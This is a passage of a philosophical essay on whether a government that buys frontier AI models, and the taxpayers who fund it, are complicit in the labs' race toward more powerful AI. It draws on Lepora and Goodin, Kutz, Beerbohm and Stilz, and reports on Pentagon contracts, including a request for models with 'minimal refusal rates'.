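Even if the argument excuses the most careful lab, it does little to excuse a government that buys from all of them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four labs contracts with identical ceilings, which did not widen any lab's lead. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good, so a successful plea of necessity would change the verdict.

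### Grading the state's part

Suppose the labs do wrong by racing. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, had cases such as aid agencies in refugee camps in mind when they developed their theory of complicity. In a short account of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they hold that an accomplice's contribution must be causal, or at least potentially causal. They regard people who carry out a wrong together as more than complicit, because these people are co-principals and each is fully responsible for the wrong.

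How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and on whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. Badness is the seriousness of the main wrong. Contribution covers how essential the accomplice's help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether they could undo it and whether they helped plan the wrong. Shared purpose is how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

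Responsibility multiplies the other factors that determine blame, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame. An accomplice can also deserve more blame than the person they help. The reading notes *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)* quote the book's example of Sam, who makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

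Under the formula as written, shared purpose can produce blame even when the contribution is zero, but there is no complicity without at least a potential contribution. The formula also adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness, so whoever scores shared purpose has to account for how bad the purpose is.

A potential contribution is enough. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a back-up assassin who never has to fire still contributes, because the first assassin might have missed. Similarly, the government's money may make no difference today if another customer would have bought the same computing power, but it might sustain the lab through a later slump in commercial demand.

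#### Buying a ready-made model

A federal department that buys access to GPT-6 Astra to summarize letters from the public acts voluntarily. Its officials know that the money goes to OpenAI, and they can read the labs' warnings in the newspaper. It is less clear whether they should know that racing is wrong, because philosophers and economists disagree so much about it, so responsibility is fairly high but not complete.

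The state's financial contribution is small, as the previous section explained, and it is also remote. OpenAI built the model before the department ordered anything, and OpenAI alone decides how to use the proceeds. The department can stop ordering at any time, although it cannot take back what its money has already paid for. It also does not share the labs' purpose in racing to build more powerful models, since a department that wants its letters summarized would be just as satisfied if no lab ever built one.

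#### Paying for development

The July 2025 contracts covered more than the sale of software. According to The Intercept, all four had an information-sharing clause that let the labs receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The labs would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. An amendment of 27 February 2026 provided for OpenAI to place its engineers with military units.

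The Pentagon can't easily claim that it never considered that the labs' models might pose risks. The same contracts required the labs to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise" and mitigate those risks. But DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's AI office was not fully open about whether and how it had vetted the four labs' models before awarding the contracts.

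How much the contracts contributed to the race depends on what the labs developed under them. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced that the awards were to speed up military adoption of AI and develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Software that plans the delivery of spare parts does not bring a lab much closer to superhuman AI. All four contracts also mention the hope of refining frontier models themselves, which is more troubling, but no outsider has shown that a lab's general models improved as a result. The Pentagon later added items to the list of what it was buying, and the government has blacked out their descriptions.

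Shared purpose is the hardest factor to judge because the answer depends on which purpose counts. If it is the wish to get powerful AI before a rival does, the Pentagon and the labs largely share it. The White House seems to share it too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the September accord with the labs as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If only a wrongful aim counts, such as wanting to endanger people, the Pentagon and the labs share none, since neither wants a catastrophe.

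Putting invented numbers between 0 and 1 into the formula shows how much turns on that choice:

| Factor | Ready-made model | Development contract |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Badness of racing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contribution | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0.3 |
| Blame | 0.028 | 0.414 |

The development contract scores almost 15 times worse than the ready-made purchase, but shared purpose accounts for about two-thirds of the contract's score. If shared purpose is set to zero, the score falls to 0.144, about five times that of the ready-made purchase. Choosing other numbers can easily change the ratio, but it would be much harder to reverse the order, since a state that pays for development knows more about the dangers and has more say in what the lab makes.

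A state could go further and become a co-principal. If a government and a lab agreed on a plan to reach superhuman AI first, with the government supplying power stations and secrecy and the lab supplying the researchers, the race would be the government's own project. Nothing The Intercept obtained shows such an agreement.

#### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One document from the OpenAI contract, a version labelled P00003, shows a state trying to change how a model behaves. It listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would test and refine for the Pentagon. It defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

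OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was the final text. OpenAI's spokesman said that the text appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. OpenAI also says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

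It is unclear whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard this, and days later said it was not final. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate paper accepting some version of P00003. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted everything under it.

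We therefore don't know whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. There is much better evidence that the Pentagon asked for it, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. The request matters more than OpenAI's answer for judging the state, just as a customer who asks a locksmith to break into a house does wrong even if the locksmith refuses.

But the Pentagon asked for obedience, and an obedient model isn't necessarily more capable. If the military used such a model to pick targets unlawfully, the state would be the principal wrongdoer and OpenAI the accessory. Race risk arises less directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over its restrictions and turned to more compliant labs, it gave all of them a reason to loosen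 restraints, however little it was spending. A government that goes as far as threatening a lab begins to resemble Sam.

### Accessories to an accessory

If the state only contributes to the labs' wrong, citizens who contribute to the state's purchase are accessories to an accessory. In the earlier example, a woman hands her drunk brother the car keys. Suppose her flatmate had lent her the money to fill the tank that afternoon. Even if the flatmate knew about the brother's drinking, most people would blame the flatmate much less than the woman, and many wouldn't blame the flatmate at all.

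Philosophers have written less about such chains than about single acts of helping. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, introduces "indirect complicity". He also holds that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy, whereas Lepora and Goodin allow that some accomplices, like the bank teller, are not to blame. On Mellema's view, a taxpayer who is blameless for paying her taxes cannot be an accomplice through that payment, directly or indirectly.

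One way to extend Lepora and Goodin's formula is to treat the purchase itself as the wrong to which the citizen contributes. They tie an accomplice's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how blameworthy the wrongdoer is, so the calculation leaves out the state's responsibility. With the numbers for the ready-made model, the purchase has a badness of 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. If the nurse were fully responsible and contributed as large a share to the purchase as the state contributes to the race, her blame would be 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.002, one-fourteenth of the state's. Her actual share of the funding is closer to one in 150 million.

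An extra step in the chain does not reduce responsibility. If the GSA bought the same models through a reseller, the nurse would be no less involved. Otherwise, officials could make citizens innocent by hiring a middleman. Christopher Kutz, who thinks people can be accountable for taking part in a wrong even if they make no difference to it, would also reject the idea that responsibility shrinks with each step.

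The chain gets shorter if citizens are co-authors of the purchase, because they then stand one step from the race, as the state does.

### Paying for prevention when there is nobody to repay

Reparations are based on a loss that a court or commission can quantify. The risk from an AI race may never harm anyone, or it may harm more people than anyone could compensate. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Human extinction would leave no one to pay or receive compensation.

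If Finkelstein is right that risk is itself a harm, a state could compensate people for the danger now. Americans would largely be paying themselves, but payments to the farmer in Malawi would at least go to someone who bears the risk without having a say. The payments would not make her any less likely to die, however, so she would presumably prefer the state to spend the money on reducing the danger.

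If citizens would owe a share of the cost of a catastrophe to which their state contributed, they already have a reason to help make it less likely. Similarly, a woman who must pay if her dog bites the postman has a duty to mend the hole in her fence before it bites anyone. A theory that assigns shares of a debt could assign shares of the work of prevention in much the same way.

The size of the debt is harder to determine, because there is no damage to measure. One could use the expected loss. Suppose a year's purchases add one chance in a million of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million, or about 7 cents for each of 150 million taxpayers. These figures are invented, and a hundredfold disagreement among experts about the probability would change the bill by the same factor.

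What the money buys matters at least as much as the amount. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, while firms that can hide new capabilities for longer have more reason to break it. This supports funding public safety research and requiring labs to disclose what they have built. But safety spending appears to have limits. By Gan's figures, even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule on pace.

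The White House accord contains no such rule, and even its safety controls are voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If Gan is even roughly right, citizens may contribute most by applying political pressure for a binding limit, which takes more time than money.

Prevention has one advantage over ordinary compensation, which can miss the people who were harmed. If a factory poisons a village and pays for a clinic somewhere else, the villagers can still complain. A global catastrophe would threaten everyone, so a state that raised the risk slightly by buying AI but lowered it by more through safety work would have protected the same people it endangered. They would have little left to complain about if the reduction was real. But the state would have to show this when nobody can measure race risk directly, and it would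 be judging its own case.

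## Beerbohm's account of democratic complicity

If the nurse in Ohio had paid no federal income tax in 2025, the General Services Administration would still have made its agreement with OpenAI. If she had voted differently in 2024, Donald Trump would still have won her state by more than 600,000 votes. Much the same is true of almost every other citizen. If making no difference excuses each of them, then only a few officials are responsible for a purchase that millions of people paid for.

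A 1975 example by Jonathan Glover casts doubt on this kind of defence. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. Every bandit can now say that he harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

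"I made no difference" can therefore be true and still be a bad excuse. It may be a better excuse for taxpayers than for bandits, though, because the bandits planned the raid together, while most taxpayers have never heard of the purchase.

Another way to answer the defence is to multiply a tiny chance of making a difference by the size of the difference. This works for a vote in a close election between candidates who disagree about the issue, but it works badly here. Federal agencies had already obligated $675 million under AI contracts by 2024, when Joe Biden was president, so even a vote that decided the election might not have decided whether the government bought AI. If the nurse shares responsibility, it is probably for some reason other than her power to change the outcome.

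### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In February 1945 British and American bombers started a firestorm in Dresden that killed about 25,000 people. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds that everyone who took part in the bombing is implicated in the firestorm. He regards the raids as inhumane and strategically worthless, and thinks this should have been obvious at the time. But about 8,000 men flew in them, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown, so a crewman could truthfully tell a survivor that nothing he did had changed what happened to her.

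Kutz thinks this reply is true but irrelevant. It relies on what he calls the individual difference principle, which makes people accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only for the difference they made. He replaces it with a complicity principle, under which people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, and for what the group does together, whatever difference they made themselves.

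To participate intentionally, a person must intend to do their part in a collective act. Their part is whatever they ought to do for the group to achieve its shared goal. A navigator who guides a bomber to Dresden meets this condition even if he dislikes the mission. Schwenkenbecher notes that the definition requires little, which is one reason philosophers have found it useful for thinking about citizens.

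Participation meets only what Kutz calls the "threshold condition" of accountability, which means the navigator must answer for the bombing in some way. How a survivor, a fellow crewman or a stranger should respond to him depends on how each is related to him and to the harm. Kutz also distinguishes the accountability the navigator shares as a member of the group from the accountability he would have for something he did directly, such as shooting a prisoner.

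#### Objections to Kutz

It can be hard to tell who belongs to the group. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, imagines a journalist travelling in Iraq with a military unit that kills a civilian. He asks whether she shares responsibility for the death, and whether it matters that she is "embedded" with the unit or comes from one of the countries fighting the war. She depends on the soldiers and may hope they succeed, but her job is to report.

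Critics also deny that the Dresden case gives us any reason to adopt a principle of responsibility that dispenses with causation. Suppose two boys throw stones that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Neither boy made a difference to the outcome, but it would be odd to conclude that neither helped to break the window. Similarly, each crewman may have helped to cause the firestorm even though it would have happened without him, and we could then hold him responsible for his causal part in it.

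Dispensing with causation also creates a problem. Suppose an airman was eager to bomb Dresden, but his plane broke down on the runway. He intended to do his part as much as anyone. He deserves criticism for what he tried to do, but it seems wrong to hold him accountable for deaths to which he contributed nothing. Kutz could reply that the airman crosses the threshold but owes less than the others, but then what he owes seems to depend partly on causation.

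A taxpayer presents the opposite difficulty, because she contributes something without clearly intending to take part. The nurse's employer withholds her income tax before she sees it. If she thinks of paying it as doing her part in anything, it is probably in funding pensions, roads and an army, not in helping a lab build more powerful AI. Kutz considers people who fail or refuse to see how their actions contribute to a collective harm, but his account fits a bomber crew much better than a taxpayer like the nurse.

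Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, offers an alternative account in which a person's professional role can make them complicit if that role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This would cover a purchasing officer at the GSA, whose job makes no sense apart from the agency's rules and aims, but not a nurse at a private hospital, unless being a citizen is itself a role of this kind. Eric Beerbohm's view is close to treating citizenship that way, and his publisher summarises it by calling complicity "the professional hazard of democratic citizenship".

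### From the ballot to the injustice

Beerbohm argues that theories of democracy have neglected the double position of citizens, who make the law and also have to obey it. A peasant who pays for a king's unjust war can say that the king forced her to pay and never asked her opinion. The nurse can also say that she was forced to pay, but her government did ask her opinion, at least by holding elections. Having to obey may excuse what she does as a subject, but it doesn't explain what she did, or failed to do, as one of the people who choose the government.

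Beerbohm's argument in *In Our Name* begins with the vote and culminates in a chapter called "Democratic Complicity". He agrees that a single vote almost never decides an election, but he thinks it still plays a causal role because it changes the final count. The count can matter even when the winner is certain, since a president who wins by a wide margin can more easily claim a mandate.

He then argues that by helping to put officials in office, voters sponsor the power those officials use. If the officials use that power unjustly, their voters have contributed to the injustice, though from a distance and usually without wanting it.

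Someone who voted for the loser has not contributed in this way. Beerbohm still does not think she is free of responsibility, because she supports and benefits from the institutions through which the winner acts. Even if the nurse voted against Trump, she pays taxes to his administration, obeys its regulations and relies on its courts.

Citizens can also be complicit by doing nothing to reform an unjust institution, or by failing to notice an injustice because they have never thought about what justice requires. They therefore can't escape complicity by staying home on election day or avoiding the news. Beerbohm thinks the obligation to participate is greater when citizens risk becoming accomplices to wrongdoing.

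Beerbohm sums up his view in the Democratic Principle, under which a person is liable for causally contributing to political injustice through a democratic role. He is mainly concerned with moral responsibility for wrongdoing. A citizen who is liable in his sense is open to criticism, but "liable" does not mean task-responsible.

#### The weak step about benefits

The argument depends least on controversial claims when it concerns people who voted for the officials responsible. It is much less secure for people who opposed them, because it then has to rely on support and benefit. Jubb gives a reason to doubt that benefit is enough. A shopkeeper may do better after someone unjustly drives a competitor out of business, but neither benefiting from this nor hoping for it would by itself give the shopkeeper a special duty to cover the competitor's losses.

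Jubb also doubts that we can say how much anyone benefits from having a state. We would have to compare the nurse's life with the life she would have had without a state, but she might have been a very different person without the institutions that shaped her and her family. His objection applies less to narrower benefits. If the nurse gets a faster reply from a federal office because its staff use ChatGPT, we know roughly what the benefit is, though it is very small and she never asked for it.

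If omissions are enough for complicity, Beerbohm's account does not need to appeal to benefit. A citizen who voted against the government could still have objected to what it did afterwards. Her responsibility then depends on what she could have done and how great a burden it would have been. Alex Zakaras, who draws on Beerbohm, uses the same considerations to explain the fault of people whom the law compels to pay. On this view, some opponents of the government are not responsible, because they objected as much as anyone could reasonably ask.

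### Accessories, with some exceptions

Readers could easily disagree about whether Beerbohm treats citizens as principals or accessories. In an endorsement of the book, the political theorist Lucas Swaine says it rests on "the idea of citizens as political coprincipals". Beerbohm also describes democratic citizens as equal co-authors of the law.

Beerbohm usually treats citizens as accessories to injustice. They become coprincipals if they deliberately act together to bring the injustice about, as when people vote for a candidate because he promises to expel a minority and they want him to do it. Most voters are not coprincipals, because they choose between two or three candidates based on many issues at once and cannot know in advance what decisions the winner will face.

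Citizens can also become coprincipals by making law directly. If Ohio held a referendum on whether to give a lab public land for a data centre, a person who voted yes would be helping to make the decision, not only choosing a representative. Beerbohm accepts that this kind of participation is morally riskier. That is in tension with his support for compulsory citizen juries, since the state would be forcing people to take on a more serious kind of responsibility.

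The nurse did not vote on the OpenAI agreement, let alone try to bring about a dangerous race. On this account she would be at most an accessory to the state, which may itself be only an accessory to the labs.

#### Degrees of responsibility

Responsibility comes in degrees on Beerbohm's view. The Democratic Principle refers to both a person's contribution and the role through which they make it, so a senator can be far more responsible than a voter. His phrase "complicity footprint", for the total that citizens should try to reduce, also suggests that complicity can be larger or smaller.

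The principle does not say how to compare citizens with one another. Consider three people in the nurse's street:

- A retired teacher voted for a candidate who promised to regulate AI, and who broke the promise after winning.
- A mechanic voted for a small party that opposed the AI race but had no chance of winning.
- A student thought every candidate would do something unjust, and stayed at home.

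The teacher contributed most to the winner's power, but she had good reason to expect something better. The mechanic contributed nothing to it, although he might have done more good by backing a candidate who could win. The student contributed nothing through voting and gave up an opportunity. It seems reasonable to judge the student more harshly than the teacher, but only if what each knew and could have done matters more than how much each contributed to the result.

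Dividing responsibility by the number of citizens raises another problem. Nili considers the suggestion that people are complicit in their country's dealings with foreign kleptocrats only if they each gain a lot from them. He objects that if Luxembourg's population boomed, each citizen would gain less but would have just as strong a duty to oppose the country accepting stolen money.

This seems right about the duty to object, since writing to a minister is no harder in a more populous country, but wrong about the cost of compensation. If Luxembourg had to pay a fixed sum, each citizen's share would fall as the population grew. The nurse's share of the AI purchase, about one in 150 million, may therefore be relevant to how much she would have to pay, but it may have very little bearing on whether she ought to speak up.

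### What citizens owe

Beerbohm asks citizens to shrink their complicity footprint by opposing injustices and acting to offset them. He does not ask everyone to become an activist. He considers taking part in public deliberation admirable but optional, whereas many democratic theorists regard it as a central duty.

The main duty concerns belief. Citizens have to work out some basic principles of justice, check them against objections and revise them when the objections are good. The principles can be rough, as long as citizens can use them to make political decisions. Citizens can test their principles by talking to friends or reading a writer they expect to disagree with. Relying on party labels and other shortcuts is not enough.

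For the nurse, one such principle might be that a government should not help expose people to a grave danger unless those people benefit enough to justify the risk. She needs to ask herself whether she would accept this principle if it delayed a treatment for one of her patients. She can do this without knowing how GSA contracts work or estimating the chance of catastrophe herself.

Beerbohm leaves the details of policy to representatives. In return, representatives have to consider their constituents' moral principles when they reason about policy. They do not have to obey those principles, but they should start by giving them the same weight as their own.

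This seems unlikely to work in a district of about 760,000 people. If constituents develop their principles privately, their representative may never hear most of those principles. The ones she does hear will conflict, and constituents who have not argued with one another will have had little chance to resolve the conflicts. If she receives 400 letters demanding a slower AI race and 300 demanding a faster one, she still has to decide for herself.

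### Applying the argument to the nurse

Beerbohm's 2012 book does not discuss AI. Applying his argument to a taxpayer whose government buys frontier models requires at least these premises.

| Premise | Fact it needs | The nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase contributes to an injustice. | Racing wrongs people, and the purchase helps the labs to race. | Doubtful for ready-made models, more plausible for development contracts |
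| She contributed to the purchase through a democratic role. | She voted for an official with power over it, or failed to object when she could have. | Depends on how she voted and what she did later |
| If she opposed those officials, she is still tied to the purchase. | She supports the institutions that made it, or benefits from them. | True, but this may not be enough for complicity |
| She could have known that there was something to object to. | The purchase was public, and so were the warnings about the race. | True of the GSA agreement, less so of the Pentagon contracts |
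| She has not offset her contribution. | She has done little to oppose the race or reduce its danger. | Depends on her |

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a citizen voted for Trump in November 2024. The GSA announced its agreement with OpenAI almost two years later, so the agreement could not have influenced her vote. She sponsored his power to make such deals, but in that sense she sponsored everything his administration has bought, including office supplies.

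Her omissions may matter more. The announcement came in September 2026, a few weeks before the congressional elections, and she could have taken ten minutes to ask the candidates what they thought of the AI race. If she knew enough to be worried and did nothing, she bears some responsibility according to the argument, provided the purchase contributes to an injustice.

The fourth premise raises the question of excusable ignorance. The nurse could have read about the GSA's terms on the day of the announcement, but the public learned about the information-sharing clauses in the Pentagon's contracts only when The Intercept published them in 2026. Citizens therefore had less chance to oppose the more troubling purchases.

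#### Paying tax without voting

In March 2026, Jacobin's *We Aren't All Complicit in US Warmongering* argued against the idea that federal income tax makes Americans complicit in war. It replied to a writer named Robinson, who had calculated how taxpayers' money paid for missiles. The article rejected the "faux umbilical cord of federal taxes" and found it implausible that the taxes of someone on a fairly ordinary income had funded a massacre.

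The Democratic Principle gives Jacobin some support, because paying tax is not a democratic role. A Canadian nurse in the same Ohio hospital and a 17-year-old with a well-paid summer job both pay US income tax but cannot vote in federal elections. If paying tax were enough to make someone complicit, they would be as complicit as the American nurse, and a billionaire who never voted could be thousands of times more complicit than any of them.

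Beerbohm holds that citizens become complicit by misusing or neglecting their democratic role, so someone who does not vote can still be complicit. Paying taxes matters mainly because it supports the institutions that act unjustly. It strengthens the case against someone who ignored an opportunity to object, but it does little to establish complicity by itself.

This also explains what is wrong with the accounting in the dispute over missiles. Calculating that a taxpayer paid for a thousandth of a missile, or a cent's worth of ChatGPT, measures the part of her connection to the state that she controls least, since she can write a letter but cannot lawfully withhold the money.

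### Purchases without a vote in Congress

Beerbohm writes mostly about lawmakers, so his argument may not apply to decisions by unelected agency staff. The GSA made its agreement with OpenAI without a vote in Congress.

Voters are still connected to these purchases, though less directly. They elect the president, who appoints the head of the GSA, and Congress approves the budgets from which agencies pay OpenAI. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, he did not ask Congress first. A president who can end such purchases could also have prevented them, so the relevant vote is mainly the one for president. Members of Congress share responsibility if they could have stopped the purchases and chose not to.

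Nili thinks decisions by an elected leader generally bind citizens even if most of them disagree. He discusses Mexico's former defence minister, whom American prosecutors accused of taking bribes from a drug cartel. Most Mexicans wanted the United States to try him, but the United States returned him after their president demanded it. In Nili's view, the United States was entitled to treat the president's wishes as Mexico's. He argues that because citizens keep the benefits of agreements they voted against, they should not be able to opt out of the burdens.

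That supports making citizens pay for an executive decision, but it gives much less support to calling them accessories to the decision, because a Mexican who publicly opposed the minister's return did not help bring it about. An American who publicly opposed the deal with OpenAI could likewise owe a share of any resulting costs without being complicit.

Jubb would ask whether the purchase was a public act of the state. On his account, citizens participate in an act when what they do intentionally depends on and supports its goals and constraints. An agency that openly buys software under the usual rules is pursuing the state's business, not a private scheme of its officials, whether or not Congress votes on each order.

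An executive purchase reduces the opportunity to object in time. A bill usually spends weeks or months in Congress, where a constituent can ask her representative to oppose it. The nurse could object to the GSA agreement only after the government had committed itself to the terms. This weakens the case that she neglected her role before the deal, but not the case about the orders agencies have placed since then, because the government is free to stop ordering.

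On Beerbohm's account, she may be more complicit if her city spends $50,000 on ChatGPT than if the Pentagon spends $50 million, at least if the city's purchase advances the race at all. City councils often vote on large contracts in public meetings, where she could speak. Her vote also counts for more in city elections. If 20,000 people vote in them, hers is one vote in 20,000, compared with about one in 155 million in the 2024 presidential election.

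### Whether it asks too much

In a 2015 conference paper, Caleb Miller asks whether people are still responsible for their political community if influencing it would mean giving up other goals in life, such as time with their families, and might achieve nothing. He points out that wealthy people can often exercise far more influence while sacrificing much less. For example, a technology investor can have dinner with a senator, while a nurse who works night shifts and writes to the senator gets an automated reply.

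The problem grows with the number of injustices. If a citizen spent one hour a month on each of 20 wrongs in which her government might be involved, she would spend 240 hours a year, or six working weeks. If her representative hides what he does in committee, or supports a bad contract in exchange for a good law, she may not be able to tell what to oppose.

Beerbohm replies that the duties have to fit around people's private obligations. He therefore makes deliberation optional, lets citizens rely on rough principles and gives lawmakers the detailed work. He also wants to change institutions so that citizens can avoid complicity more easily. But he does not promise that existing democracies will prove acceptable. Andrew Sabl, reviewing the book for *Perspectives on Politics*, called him "fearless in suggesting that our current political practices may defy justification".

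The reply is good on the duty to think, because most people can find time to consider whether their government should help companies to race. It is less convincing as a defence of the charge that people who have thought about it remain accessories. If the nurse has done everything Beerbohm can reasonably ask, she may still have a footprint because she supports the institutions, but it is unclear what we would be criticising her for. It would be better to say that she is connected to a wrong but not at fault.

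Citizens with limited time must also choose which injustices to address. Nili reports that Zakaras thinks they should consider how severe each injustice is, how many people it affects, how much the government contributes to it and how much the government could do to reduce it. By these standards the AI race deserves attention, but government purchases from the labs probably don't deserve much, because they add little to the race. The nurse would do better to spend her hour asking for a limit on the pace of development than asking the GSA to cancel a discount.

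Nili himself doubts that trying to avoid complicity is the right way to decide what to do. Many Americans have boycotted Tesla to avoid complicity in Elon Musk's political conduct. But Musk takes climate change more seriously than Trump does, and Trump may be less willing to listen to him about it if he is less rich. By reducing their own complicity, the boycotters may have made American climate policy slightly worse.

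Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the nurse persuades her city to stop buying from the most careful lab, and it switches to a cheaper, more reckless one. She could reduce her footprint further by persuading the city to buy no AI at all, but if other customers are waiting for the computing power, the labs will keep racing just as fast. A neighbour who uses ChatGPT every day but successfully campaigns for a binding limit on the labs would do far more for the people at risk.

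## Stilz's account of liability in an authorized state

Suppose the nurse in Ohio has done everything Beerbohm could reasonably ask of her. She voted against the administration that made the deal with OpenAI and has written to every candidate in her district about the AI race, so she has good grounds to deny being an accessory. The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks that someone in the nurse's position can still owe a share of the costs if their state does wrong.

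Stilz's "Collective Responsibility and the State" (2011) is about war and doesn't discuss AI. She claims only that citizens have task-responsibility, a duty to help put things right that doesn't depend on fault. She thinks they have this duty because the right kind of state exercises their rights for them, much as a guardian manages a ward's property.

### Why a state's debts fall on its citizens

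Stilz's argument starts from the view that some states are moral persons that we can hold responsible separately from their citizens (Munro, 2015, *Should Citizens Pay for the Costs of Their State's Unjust Actions?*). A state has rules for turning many people's views into one decision, and officials who carry the decision out. It also keeps its obligations when the people change, as when the US Treasury repays bonds it sold under earlier presidents.

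A group can even decide something that every member opposes, as the philosopher Philip Pettit showed in a 2007 article on corporate responsibility. Suppose three officials vote on whether an AI model is useful, safe and affordable, and their agency buys it if a majority says yes to each question. The first official finds it useful and safe but too expensive. The second finds it useful and affordable but unsafe, and the third finds it safe and affordable but useless. Each official would reject the purchase, but every question gets two yes votes, so the agency buys the model. If the model does damage, it makes sense to say that the agency chose to buy it, though none of the officials did.

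A state gets most of its money from the people it governs. When it pays compensation, they pay higher taxes or get worse services, so Stilz needs to explain why the state may pass the cost on to them.

Stilz doesn't base citizens' liability on consent, because most citizens never made what Stilz calls a "membership bargain", in which people accept burdens in return for the benefits of belonging. A shareholder did make one when she chose to buy shares that she hoped to profit from and could have sold. She can hardly complain when her company pays for an oil spill and her dividend falls. The nurse, however, is a citizen because she was born in Ohio. To leave the United States, she would have to give up her job, part from her friends and find another country willing to admit her, and she would then live under a different state that could run up debts of its own.

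Stilz also doesn't want to let citizens off for that reason, because states would then be "responsibility-laundering machines" that do grave harm for which nobody is liable. Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, replies that sweeping liability might turn states into "scapegoating machines". Stilz told him she meant the worry about victims only as a reason to look for an argument. Her argument comes from Hobbes and Kant.

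### What Stilz takes from Hobbes and Kant

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people set up a sovereign by saying something equivalent to "I authorise all his actions". Every subject is therefore the author of everything the sovereign does. Hobbes concludes that when King David had his innocent subject Uriah killed, David sinned against God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

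Stilz keeps the idea that the state exercises rights that belong to its citizens, so that they, as the owners, must answer for how it uses them. But she doesn't think they have signed a blank cheque. To say what the rights are, she turns to Immanuel Kant. He held that everyone has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition that secures it, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

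1. Everyone has an equal right to freedom, which means independence from other people's arbitrary choices.
2. People disagree about what this right requires. If two neighbours each enforce their own view of where the boundary runs, the stronger one gets the land and neither is secure.
3. Both neighbours need a public authority to decide for them, and they do better by accepting its decisions even though some will be mistaken.
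4. If a state interprets their rights credibly, they have moral reason to accept its judgements, and so they authorize it whether or not they agreed to join.
5. Because the state acts on their authority, they owe a share of the cost when its judgements lead to wrongful harm.

Huseby (2017), in *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?*, compares the third step to football, where both teams need a referee to rule on offside even though the referee sometimes gets it wrong. The comparison also shows why the fifth step is harder to accept, since players have to abide by the referee's mistakes but don't have to compensate anyone for the damage.

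Stilz uses Kant's test of whether a whole people could possibly consent to a state's laws to decide whether that state interprets rights credibly. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant applies the test to a war tax. Subjects can't call the tax unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since for all they know it may be necessary. A policy can therefore pass the test and still be a bad idea. But a war tax that fell on some landowners and spared others of the same class would fail the test, because the people as a whole could never agree to it.

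Stilz concludes that only a democratic legal state counts as authorized. Such a state guarantees its citizens' personal inviolability, basic subsistence and freedom of belief and expression. Its system of private rights treats them as equals, and they have a democratic voice and vote. She thinks the United States and Britain qualified in 2003.

### Needless repainting and gambling debts

Even an authorized state can do things that aren't on its citizens' behalf. Stilz compares the state to a guardian. Suppose a guardian hires a painter for his ward's house, although the old paint would have lasted another five years. The ward's estate still has to pay the painter, because looking after the house is part of the guardian's job, even if he did it badly. But if he loses money at a casino, the debt is his own. Repainting could easily cost more than an evening's gambling, so the size of the mistake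 doesn't explain the difference. The debts fall on different people because the guardian was making a judgement about the ward's interests when he hired the painter, but not when he gambled.

Stilz applies the same reasoning to the invasion of Iraq as to the repainting case, though the costs were far greater. A state could rightly attack first to defend its citizens against an evil regime that was about to use weapons of mass destruction, so a pre-emptive war is a possible exercise of their rights. If a state judges that it faces such a regime, its decision to go to war can bind its citizens even if that judgment is gravely wrong. Stilz thought the invasion was arguably an illegal war of aggression, but still concluded that American and British taxpayers were liable for the damage.

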